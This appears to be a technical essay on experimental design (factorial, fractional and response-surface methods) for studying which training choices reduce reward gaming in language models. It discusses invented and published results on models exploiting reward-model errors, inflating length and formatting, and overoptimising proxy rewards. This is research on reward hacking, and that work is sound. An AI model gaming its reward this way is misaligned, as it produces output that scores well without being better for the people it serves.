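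With one seed per combination, the experiment can't separate the interaction between a particular model and dataset from chance differences between training runs. The averages are more reliable, since each model's average covers thirteen runs and each dataset's covers eight. The published confidence intervals are narrow (0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B, for example), but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. They should be wider, by an amount that depends on how much results vary when the same combination is trained again with a different seed.

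The team also scored the models on the eight questions used in most earlier studies, which give a single misalignment rate. That rate tracked the overall size of the change well, but training on the insecure-code dataset gave a rate of 0.00 despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. An experiment that crossed training choices but measured only this rate could miss an effect on a particular behaviour.

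### Averages over recipes that nobody would use

A developer might object that a main effect averages over combinations nobody would deploy. In the invented table, the penalty's main effect of −10 points gives half its weight to recipes with a learned reward, so it isn't useful to a developer committed to verifiable rewards. In practice, the marginality rule means that analysts shouldn't interpret a main effect by itself when the factor takes part in an interaction. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, traces this rule to Fisher's account of interaction.

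We can instead report the effect for the recipe in use, calculated from the same runs. For a recipe with a verifiable reward and a large model, adding the two relevant interactions to the main effect gives −10 + 8 − 4 = −6 points, which matches the ablation. Yates did this calculation for fertilizers and added that the other combinations can still be valuable. If a variety that nobody grows responds unusually well to fertilizer, a plant breeder may want to use it.

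This reply is correct, but the estimate becomes less precise because each interaction added to the main effect has its own error. The table gives the variance of the penalty's estimated effect from 16 runs.

*Variance of one factor's estimated effect, from 16 runs on four factors*

| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average over all recipes | 0.25σ² |
| Given the reward type, averaged over the rest | 0.5σ² |
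| For one exact recipe, assuming no interactions among three or more factors | σ² |
| For one exact recipe, with no assumptions about interactions | 2σ² |
| For one exact recipe, changing one factor at a time | 0.625σ² |

The factorial design estimates average effects more precisely than ablation does, and also the effect for a particular recipe if most interactions are negligible. If the developer wants the effect for one recipe and can't rule out any interactions, ablation around that recipe is more than three times as efficient. This gives analysts a strong incentive to drop interactions from the model.

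### Dropping interactions after a test

Researchers commonly test each interaction and drop it if it isn't statistically significant. Yates gave similar advice in 1935. In an experiment on peas, nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash and by 19.6 pounds with it. The interaction was not significant, so Yates recommended the average, 33.7 pounds, as the best estimate of nitrogen's effect unless a series of experiments showed the same interaction.

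Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* that leaving interactions out of the analysis can give wrong answers. Of the 27 factorial experiments they examined, published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 used this "short" model. When the team added the interactions, more than half of those experiments' results lost significance.

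The short model estimates a treatment's average effect, but the researcher usually wants its effect without the other treatments. With balanced data, the average is correct, but it differs from the effect the researcher wants by the size of the interaction. In the invented table, the short model would give −10 points for the penalty, although its effect under a learned reward is −18. Testing for an interaction is poor protection against this error, because a real interaction often fails to reach significance.

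Suppose identical runs have a standard deviation of 8 points and the developer runs each of the 16 combinations once. The standard error of every effect is then 4 points. A test at the 5 per cent level fails to detect the true 8-point interaction between the penalty and the reward about 48 per cent of the time. When that happens, the developer drops the interaction and reports an interval centred near −10, which contains the true value of −18 less than half the time. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, nominal 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value only about 72 per cent of the time.

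Muralidharan and colleagues also point out that statistically significant interactions tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in a small experiment. The true interaction between the penalty and scale is −4 points. With the same 16 runs, the developer would detect it about 17 per cent of the time, and the significant estimates would average about −10 points.

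Running each combination three times, for 48 runs in total, would raise the chance of detecting the larger interaction to about 93 per cent. But detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between a factor's effects in two settings, takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Muralidharan and colleagues discuss several remedies. The simplest is to keep all the interactions in the model and accept the wider intervals. Newer statistical methods can recover some of the lost precision when the interactions are close to zero, and remain valid when they are not. Shi, Ding and Wang (2024), in *Forward selection and post-selection inference in factorial designs*, instead develop ways of drawing inferences after selecting interactions, including when the selection is wrong.

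If the separate effects matter most, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the interaction cells empty and using those runs for the baseline and for each treatment alone. For training choices, this means going back to one-at-a-time ablation, which can't reveal that one safeguard compensates for the removal of another.

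## The case for running a chosen fraction of the combinations

An experimenter who can't run all sixteen combinations can still vary all four factors with a fractional factorial design. Running all sixteen would allow estimates of fifteen effects, but five of these are interactions among three or four factors, which are hard to interpret and usually small. With ten factors, 1,024 combinations allow estimates of 10 main effects, 45 interactions between pairs and 968 interactions among three or more factors. An experimenter who is willing to treat nearly all of those 968 as negligible can do without most of the runs.

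### Building a half fraction

The experimenter starts with the full factorial in K, L and V, which has eight combinations, and sets the fourth factor in each by multiplying the three signs together. This rule, S = KLV, is called the generator. For example, a strong penalty (+1), long episodes (−1) and a learned reward (−1) multiply to +1, so the experimenter trains a large model. The table gives the eight runs and their outcomes from the invented example.

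*Half of the invented experiment*

| K | L | V | S = KLV | Tasks gamed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 34 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 18 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 36 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 16 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 20 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 16 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 10 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 10 |

Each factor is high in four runs and low in four, and each pair of factors takes each of its four combinations of levels twice. The four runs with a strong penalty average 15 per cent and the four with a weak penalty average 25, so the main effect of the penalty is −10 points. The same calculation gives −4 for episode length, −12 for the verifiable reward and +2 for scale. All four effects match those calculated from the full set of sixteen combinations.

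Every run still contributes to every main effect, so the variance of each estimate remains 4σ²/N. With eight runs, that is 0.5σ², compared with 1.25σ² for changing one factor at a time. A developer with sixteen runs could also train each of these eight combinations twice, with different seeds. This would estimate the main effects as precisely as the full factorial and measure random error directly, but the developer could no longer tell some interactions apart.

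To find which ones, multiply both sides of the generator by S. Since S times itself is always +1, this gives

$$I = KLVS$$

where I is a column of +1s. This is the defining relation, and it means that the four levels multiply to +1 in every run. Multiplying any effect by KLVS, and dropping letters that appear twice, gives the effect that shares its estimate. For KV, that leaves LS. The columns for these two interactions are identical in all eight runs, so the two are aliased. The full list is

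$$K = LVS,\quad L = KVS,\quad V = KLS,\quad S = KLV$$

$$KL = VS,\quad KV = LS,\quad KS = LV$$

Each estimate is the sum of the two effects that share it. The main effects are exactly right because the invented table has no random error and no three-factor interactions.

The eight runs give interaction estimates of +8 for the column shared by KV and LS, −4 for the one shared by KS and LV, and 0 for the one shared by KL and VS. The equation behind the table shows that the +8 comes from the interaction between the penalty and the reward, but an experimenter with only these eight runs wouldn't know that. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which short episodes lower gaming by 12 points in a small model and raise it by 4 in a large one. A developer about to adopt verifiable rewards might drop the penalty under the first explanation but would keep it under the second.

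### Telling aliased interactions apart

One extra run can help settle the question, using a combination that the half fraction leaves out: a weak penalty, long episodes, a learned reward and a large model (−−−+). If the +8 comes from KV, the model should game its reward on 40 per cent of tasks. If it comes from LS, the figure should be 32. Both predictions assume that the −4 in the other ambiguous contrast comes from KS. If it comes from LV instead, they fall by 4 points, to 36 and 28. A result of 40 would therefore identify KV and KS as the sources, as long as each contrast comes from a single interaction.

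A single run is unreliable, though. Suppose the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 8 points. Even if the developer already knew that the −4 came from the penalty and scale, they would misidentify the source of the +8 from the extra run more than a third of the time.

A better follow-up adds the four missing combinations that have a weak penalty. In the invented table their outcomes are 40, 14, 30 and 16 per cent. Among these four, the verifiable reward lowers average gaming from 35 per cent to 15, a drop of 20 points, compared with 12 in the first eight runs. The drop among the four would have been only 4 points if the interaction had been between episode length and scale. The same four runs also separate the other two pairs of confounded interactions, so twelve runs are enough to estimate all the main effects and all six two-factor interactions, provided that interactions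 among three or more factors are negligible.

A fold-over repeats every run of a design with all the signs reversed. It is useful when a main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, because the reversal changes the sign of the main effect's column but not the product of the other two columns. Reversing all four signs leaves their product unchanged, so a fold-over of this half fraction repeats the same eight combinations. Reversing the signs of only one factor produces the other eight and completes the full factorial.

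Wu (2017) argues in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* that aliased effects can be separated without more runs, which statisticians have long held to be impossible. He describes the data with conditional main effects, meaning the effect of one factor at a single level of another. In a filtration experiment with the same kind of half fraction, this replaced five significant effects with three. One of the three showed that the stirring rate mattered only at a low concentration of formaldehyde, which is much easier for an engineer to use than an interaction.

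Applied to the invented runs, this approach gives some reason to prefer KV. Under KV, the penalty's effect would be −18 points with a learned reward and only −2 with a verifiable one, so it could be described mostly as a single effect that occurs with a learned reward. Under the rival account, episode length would have two sizeable effects in opposite directions, −12 and +4. Both accounts reproduce the eight outcomes exactly, so the preference depends on believing that simple conditional effects are more common. A developer who can do the four extra runs should rely on their results instead.

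### Resolution and the number of runs

The resolution of a fraction is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation. KLVS has four letters, so this design has resolution IV. Its main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but the two-factor interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. The fractions that did poorly in the simulations by Frey and colleagues when interactions were large had this resolution. At resolution V, two-factor interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more factors.

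*Some two-level designs*

| Factors | Runs in the full factorial | Runs in the fraction | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 8 | III |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | IV |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | IV |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | V |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | V |

A resolution IV design for the eight parts of Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe would take 256,000 GPU-hours, less than twice as many as leave-one-out ablation.

Smaller fractions need more than one generator, and the choice of generators affects the design's resolution. Wu describes a design with six factors in 16 runs that sets factor 5 to the product of factors 1 and 2, and factor 6 to the product of factors 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its defining relation contains 125, 23456 and their product, 1346. The shortest term has three letters, so factor 5 is aliased with the interaction between factors 1 and 2. Setting factor 5 to 123 and factor 6 to 234 instead makes all three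 terms four letters long, which gives resolution IV with the same number of runs.

An eight-run design can accommodate at most four factors at resolution IV. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes resolution IV designs to find which scene features cause a vision model to fail, but gives the example of five factors in eight runs. Eight runs provide seven independent columns: K, L, V, KL, KV, LV and KLV. Four factors can take K, L, V and KLV. A fifth has to take a column that already measures an interaction between two of the others, which reduces the design to resolution III.

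### Screening many factors

Developers make far more than four training choices, and may want to find the few important ones before studying them closely. Plackett–Burman designs are often used for this screening. The best-known one tests up to 11 factors in 12 runs. It partially aliases each two-factor interaction with every main effect outside the pair, with a correlation of plus or minus one third. With 11 factors, the estimate of each main effect therefore includes part of each of 45 interactions.

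Wu gives an example of how this can mislead. Engineers used the 12-run design to test how seven factors affected the lifetime of repaired metal castings. They analysed only main effects and found that two factors, F and D, mattered, although the effect of D had the opposite sign from what they expected. Hamada and Wu later reanalysed the data, allowing for interactions, and settled on F and its interaction with G. F alone explained 45 per cent of the variation, and adding the interaction raised this to 90 per cent, without D. Because the aliasing is partial, the data can be enough to identify a few large interactions.

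The analysis has to be good enough to find the interactions. Yu and Joseph (2024), in *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote*, generated outcomes for a 12-run design from the equation y = 20A + 10AB + 5AC, with no random error. A standard method for choosing among many possible effects found A but missed both interactions, AB and AC. They attribute this to the method shrinking all the estimates too heavily because there were many irrelevant terms.

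Definitive screening designs give each factor three levels and need about twice as many runs as factors (13 runs for six factors). Apart from one run with every factor at its middle level, the runs come in mirror-image pairs, so two-factor interactions and curvature don't bias the estimates of main effects. Three levels suit β better than the source of the reward, because a learned reward and a verifiable one have no obvious midpoint.

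Experimenters can also choose each run after seeing the earlier results. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated experiments to use the outcomes so far to pick the next combination. They tested it on further simulations. With 15 factors and eight runs, it identified the active factors better than a fixed design optimised for the same task, but the difference disappeared from ten runs onwards. With 26 factors and 16 runs, 30 per cent of the factors it declared active were inactive, compared with 38 per cent for the fixed design.

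The method therefore helps mainly when there are fewer runs than effects to screen. Four factors have only four main effects and six two-factor interactions, so a developer who can do a dozen runs would gain little. The method may be more useful for small models that train in hours, where a developer has dozens of candidate choices.

### Three assumptions behind small fractions

Small fractions rely on assumptions about which effects are likely to be large. Effect sparsity means that only a few effects matter. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions larger than three-factor ones. Effect heredity means that interactions occur mostly when both factors have main effects (the strong form) or when at least one does (the weak form).

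In a 2006 MIT thesis, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li checked these assumptions against 113 sets of results from published factorial experiments. Li published the tally with Sudarsanam and Frey, and Yu and Joseph cite it as support for hierarchy and heredity in two-level experiments. The assumptions describe tendencies across many experiments, so any one experiment can be an exception.

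Li also found that interactions usually raise the outcome, whether experimenters set the factors to increase it or to decrease it. If this pattern carries over to reward gaming, two measures that each reduce gaming will together usually reduce it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between the penalty and the verifiable reward fits this pattern, and the rival interaction between episode length and scale does not. This is only weak evidence for KV, because none of Li's data came from training language models.

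Redundant safeguards can break the assumptions altogether. Suppose that any one of four safeguards is enough to hold gaming at 10 per cent, so that fifteen of the sixteen combinations give 10 per cent and only the one with no safeguards gives 40. All fifteen effects, from the main effects to the four-factor interaction, are then the same size, 3.75 percentage points. Sparsity and hierarchy both fail, and they also fail on a logarithmic scale.

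The result of a half fraction would then depend on which half the developer chose. The half with S = KLV includes the combination without any safeguards. It gives each safeguard a main effect of −7.5 points, twice the true value, because each estimate combines the main effect with a three-factor interaction of equal size. The half with S = −KLV omits that combination, so all eight runs would give 10 per cent and the developer would wrongly conclude that none of the safeguards had any effect. If the safeguards may be redundant, the fraction should therefore include the run with all of them removed, even if nobody would deploy that model.

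Heredity can fail too. If the effect of scale had been +4 points under a weak penalty and −4 under a strong one, instead of +6 and −2, scale would have had no main effect, but its interaction with the penalty would still have been −4. An analysis that assumed strong heredity would have ruled out that interaction from the start.

### A half fraction on a coding agent

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same half fraction to test four additions to a coding agent, a language model that writes files and runs commands. The agent wrote input files for a geophysics simulator. The additions were a documentation search tool, a sheet of reminders, a validator that the agent could call, and a final check that sent invalid files back for repair. The team scored each result from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a correct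 set of files.

The search tool lowered the average score on the validation tasks by 0.037, and none of the other additions changed it by more than 0.011. The team had chosen not to change one addition at a time because the search tool and the final check might help only when used together. But the half fraction could not separate that interaction from the one between the validator and the reminders. The published averages give a combined estimate of −0.010 for the two interactions, similar in size to three of the four main effects.

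Ho and colleagues also ran one combination from outside the fraction, with everything except the search tool. The main effects predict a score of about 0.92, and the combination scored 0.91, a difference within the variation among its three runs. This was a sensible check that needed only those three runs, although it couldn't show which interactions were present.

### A half fraction on RLHF

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, ran a half fraction on training itself. Reward models often give high scores to long, heavily formatted answers, and language models learn to produce such answers even when they are no better. Developers edit the reward model to correct this, but usually have to train against the new version to learn what the edit does. The team tried to forecast the edit's effect before training.

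The four factors were the rewards that the reward model gave to four features of an answer: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. A feature's reward is the average drop in score when only that feature is deleted. To change it, the team retrained the reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in that feature, and shifted the labels to raise or lower its reward. The generator set the coded level of the fourth factor to the product of the other three levels, which gave eight edited reward models. The interaction between headers and lists was aliased with the one between summaries and resources.

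A ninth reward model was a placebo, retrained on the same pairs with unshifted labels. Comparing each edited model with the placebo removes any effect of retraining itself. The team trained six "parents", 1.7-billion-parameter language models from earlier reinforcement-learning runs, against each of the nine reward models. This made 54 runs of 200 steps, with β fixed at 0.005 (the team varied it in separate runs). The nine runs from each parent shared a seed and an order of prompts, so neither could favour one reward model over another. The 54 runs used 770 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of what a single ScaleRL ablation used.

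For each feature k, the forecast was

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,\Delta r)\big]$$

where Δs_k is the change in the average amount of the feature, f_k is the amount in one answer, and Δr is the change that the edit makes to that answer's reward. The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt x and then averaged over prompts. The coefficient κ reflects how far training moves the model. If the answers with more headers are the ones that gain reward from an edit, the model should learn to use more headers. Wang and colleagues needed only 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and scores from the old and new reward models, so they could calculate the covariances before training. They fitted κ afterwards.

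They compared this with a covariance forecast, based only on the changes in the rewards for four features and how the features vary together. Under a rule set beforehand, they excluded two of the eight edited reward models from the main analysis because those models made answers grow uncontrollably long. The remaining six, with four rewarded features each, gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six parents, and all 20 signs were correct. The reward-based forecast also got all 20 right, so direction didn't distinguish the methods. For the size of the changes in headers, lists and length, the covariance forecast explained 82 per cent of the response and the reward-based forecast 50 per cent.

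Most of the gap came from length, where the figures were 84 and 7 per cent. Longer answers tend to contain more headers, so a reward model that scores headers more highly also rewards length. The covariance includes this side effect, which is missing from a list of the rewards for each feature. With κ carried over from the factorial runs, the method also explained 66 per cent of the response across three ordinary replacements of the reward model.

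The table shows the eight edits. Relative to the placebo, the last two columns give the change in the gap between the original reward model's score and the scores from two stronger reward models. A growing gap is the experiment's closest sign of reward gaming.

*Change in the gap between the original and stronger reward models' scores (standard deviations)*

| Headers | Lists | Summary | Resources | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
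|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.029 | +0.232 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | excluded | excluded |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | excluded | excluded |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

In the two excluded arms, 48 and 30 per cent of answers reached the length limit by step 200, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under the placebo. Excluding these arms did not make the covariance forecast look better, since it explains 83 per cent of the response when all eight arms are included. The share explained by the price forecast drops to 15 per cent.

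The exclusion does more damage to the estimates of the factors' effects. In the remaining six arms, the price of headers is high four times and low twice. The price of summaries is high only twice, both times in arms where the price of headers is also high. The columns are no longer orthogonal, and the main effects are no longer clear of two-factor interactions. Wang and colleagues estimated the overall average, four main effects and one pair of aliased interactions. Those are six quantities from six arms, so the other two pairs cannot be estimated as well. If the effect of the header price depends on the summary price, that interaction biases the estimated main effects of both.

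The two missing arms may also contain the most important interaction in the experiment. They were the only arms that combined a low penalty for headers with a high penalty for summaries, and the only ones in which length grew out of control. Analysing the other six alone could make the four factors look more independent than they are. A smaller change in the summary penalty might have kept all eight arms usable, but the team had found that smaller changes did not reliably show up in the parents' answers.

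Another weakness is that the fourth factor barely changed. Only 3 per cent of the parents' answers contained a list of resources. On those answers, the price of such a list was 0.13 standard deviations above the placebo's in one arm where it should have been low, and 0.01 below the placebo's in one where it should have been high. The sign in a design table gives only the intended level, so an experimenter has to check that each run received it.

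With these cautions, the interactions the team could estimate were moderate. By the end of training, raising the reward for list markers had increased their number by 1.12 standard deviations. The aliased pair of interactions that includes headers and lists had an effect of −0.26, roughly a quarter the size of the main effect, which is the ratio Frey considers typical.

The reward model itself showed a much stronger interaction. Deleting headers and bold text from an answer lowered its score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum. Either kind of formatting largely made up for the loss of the other.

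The gap between the reward models' scores also depended on when the team measured it. Over steps 20 to 30, the covariance forecast's ranking of the six arms had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77 and the observed ranking had reversed. The observed ranking also reversed in a replication with three parents that equalised the spread of rewards, and in another with a different training algorithm, but not in the three ordinary replacements of the reward model.

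In exploratory analyses, the late gap was largest where training had moved the model furthest from its starting point, and models moved furthest after the penalty for headers was cut. The effect of the header penalty changed sign during training. In the early steps, the gap was about 0.03 standard deviations larger in the arms with a high penalty than in those with a low one, but by the end it was about 0.09 smaller. A developer who stopped every run after 30 steps to save compute, then chose the arm with the smallest gap, would have picked the arm with the largest gap at step 200.

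## The case for fitting a response surface

When a developer relaxes the KL penalty, true quality can rise at first as the model learns what people want, then fall as it starts to exploit errors in the reward model. An experiment that tests only two levels of the penalty can miss this pattern. Suppose people prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's 60 per cent of the time under a strong penalty, 70 per cent under a moderate one and 60 per cent under a weak one. Comparing only strong with weak gives a main effect of zero, and more runs at those two levels would make that estimate more precise without revealing the improvement at the moderate level.

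A response surface is a smooth function of continuous factors, fitted to the measured outcomes. Three of the four factors in the invented experiment suit this approach: the penalty coefficient β, episode length and model size. A developer who wanted to compare learned and verifiable rewards would fit a separate surface for each reward type.

### The second-order model and its designs

The usual choice of function adds squared terms to the main effects and two-factor interactions:

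$$y = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i b_{ii}\,x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \varepsilon$$

Each b_ii measures how sharply the outcome bends as factor i changes. When every x is +1 or −1, every x² is 1, so a two-level experiment cannot separate the curvature from the overall average.

The remedy that needs the fewest extra runs is to add a few at the centre, with every factor at 0. Under the model, the corner runs average b₀ plus the sum of the b_ii, and the centre runs average b₀. The difference between the averages therefore estimates the total curvature, with variance σ²(1/n_F + 1/n_C) for n_F corner runs and n_C centre runs. According to NIST's *Response surface designs*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, main effects and interactions may be enough if the averages are about equal. But the test doesn't show which factor's effect is curved, and upward curvature in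 one factor can cancel downward curvature in another.

In a chemical example from NIST's *Single response*, yield averaged 39.6 per cent over four corner runs and 41.5 per cent over five centre runs. The 1.9-point difference was far from significant, but yields in the centre runs ranged from 29.7 to 48.3 per cent even though their settings were identical. The difference therefore had a standard error of about 5 points, and the test could easily have missed moderate curvature.

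To estimate each squared term separately, the experimenter adds two axial runs per factor, one on each side of the centre, with the other factors held at 0. The result is a central composite design. For three factors it has 8 corner runs, 6 axial runs and at least one centre run, so it needs at least 15 runs, compared with 27 for a full grid with three levels per factor. The model has ten coefficients, so 15 runs are enough to fit it and leave a little information for checking the fit. The counts in the table come from *State-of-the-Art Review of Design of Experiments for Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (Das and Tesfamariam, 2022), with one centre run in each composite design.

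*Runs needed for a second-order model*

| Factors | Coefficients | Three-level grid | Central composite | Box–Behnken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 243 | 43 | 41 |

With five factors, replacing the 32 corners with the 16-run fraction of resolution V reduces the composite design from 43 runs to 27. Experimenters usually repeat the centre run several times, because runs that differ only in their seed also measure random error. The Box–Behnken design for three factors puts its runs at the midpoints of the cube's edges and at its centre. It avoids the corners, which is useful if extreme combinations might make training collapse.

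The axial runs can lie outside the cube. If their distance from the centre is the fourth root of the number of corner runs, as NIST recommends, predictions are equally precise in every direction. For eight corners that distance is 1.68, so each factor takes five levels. Pretrained models may not exist in five sizes with exactly the right spacing. With the axial runs on the faces of the cube, at distance 1, each factor needs only three levels.

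### Screening, steepest ascent and local fit

A quadratic usually describes a whole process poorly but a small region of it fairly well, as Purdue University's lecture notes *Response Surface Methods* (2019) point out, so the experimenter has to find the right region first. The standard strategy comes from Box and Wilson's *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951). The experimenter runs a fractional factorial to identify the important factors and fit a plane, then moves in the direction in which the plane climbs fastest, the path of steepest ascent, until the outcome stops improving. Another small factorial with centre runs gives a new direction or reveals curvature. Once curvature is clear, the experimenter adds axial runs and fits the quadratic.

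NIST takes its chemical process through all of this. The first plane showed that yield rose with reaction time and hardly depended on temperature, so the path added about 50 minutes for every 3.5 °C it took off. A later experiment, around 350 minutes and 189.5 °C, found significant curvature. Four axial runs then made it possible to fit a quadratic. Setting its slopes in both factors to zero gives a predicted maximum of 77.6 per cent at about 162 °C and 367 minutes. Measured from that point, the fitted surface is

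$$\hat{y} = 77.6 - 7.25u^2 - 4.85uv - 7.55v^2$$

where u is the distance in temperature, in units of 30 °C, and v is the distance in time, in units of 50 minutes. A confirmation run at the predicted maximum yielded 76.5.

The main advantage of a fitted surface over tuning one factor at a time is that it captures interactions. In this example, the best temperature depends on the reaction time, and is about 175 °C for 300 minutes but 155 °C for 400 minutes. If model size and the penalty β interact like this, the best β found on a small model will be wrong for a large one, and the fitted surface shows by how much.

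Box and Wilson recommended the method for fields where experiments are done in sequence and error is fairly small. It suits training runs less well, because each stage has to wait for the one before it and runs with the same settings may differ considerably.

### Why the levels should be spaced by ratios

The coded value 0 means halfway between the low and high levels, so the experimenter has to choose the scale on which to measure halfway. For β between 0.0001 and 0.01, the midpoint on an ordinary scale is about 0.005, which is half the top value and fifty times the bottom one. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 0.001, which is a tenth of the top value and ten times the bottom one. The logarithmic scale suits β because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). Halving β doubles the exponent at any starting value, but subtracting 0.001 from β doubles it at 0.002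 and barely changes it at 0.1.

Episode length and model size also vary over wide ranges. Zhang allowed episodes of up to 640 tokens, and Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536. The ordinary midpoint between these limits is about 33,000 tokens, and the logarithmic midpoint is about 6,500. An extra thousand tokens probably changes more in a short episode than in a long one, although this is a guess until someone measures it. For models of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the logarithmic midpoint is about 7 billion.

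NIST warns that the path of steepest ascent depends on how the experimenter scales the factors, so two developers who coded β differently would follow different paths from the same data. A logarithmic scale cannot include β = 0, the setting that many recent recipes use.

### A curve for over-optimisation

A polynomial assumes very little about the process, so it needs many coefficients and is unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. The alternative is a formula whose shape reflects how training works. The best-known example for RLHF comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those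 labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with no KL penalty, and tracked the score that the 6-billion-parameter reward model gave its answers, which they called the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

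where π_init is the model before reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues write the second constant as β, but it is a number fitted to the curve and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. The peak follows from setting the derivative, α − β_RL − β_RL log d, to zero:

$$d^* = e^{\,\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

For example, if α = 1 and β_RL = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4. A developer who measured only at divergences of 1 and 24 would get a score of 1.0 both times and see no effect. The score is back to zero by a divergence of 55. Under this law, it always reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

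The constant α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β_RL fell steadily as the reward model grew. In the illustration, lowering β_RL from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. How far a developer should let the model drift therefore depends on the reward model, and an experiment that varied only the drift or only the reward model would not reveal this.

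The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Their result on the KL penalty is more surprising. When they varied its coefficient, β, the gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. They warn that this may be very sensitive to other training settings. If it holds elsewhere, the number of training steps is partly a substitute for the penalty, and an experiment on β should record the KL divergence of every run. Otherwise a developer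 can't tell whether a stronger penalty improved the training or had the same effect as stopping it earlier.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula by trial and error, so it has less theoretical support than it appears to. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the revised formula extrapolated substantially worse. They did make a successful advance prediction for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They chose the formula d(α − βd) using data up to n = 1,000, and it remained accurate up to n = 60,000.

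The law for reinforcement learning also fit a different family of methods, which train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. This is good evidence for the formula's shape, though a quadratic in d would have been a fairer comparison, since the early rise is closer to a straight line in d.

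### What the theory of alignment limits disputes

Two theoretical papers from 2026 disagree about that early rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, support growth with the square root of the KL divergence. They treat training as picking the best of many answers whose true rewards are normally distributed, using M noisy comparisons. With a divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as

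$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the comparisons contain too little information to justify increasing K further. A thousand times more comparisons would raise this limit by only about 7. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted growth with log M, but they involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training a language model on the reward.

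Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, argue that the square root is only an upper bound. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the exact gain in reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where β is the penalty coefficient again. The proof is short. The optimal policy satisfies log(π/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging this over answers from π, then over answers from π_ref, and subtracting gives the result.

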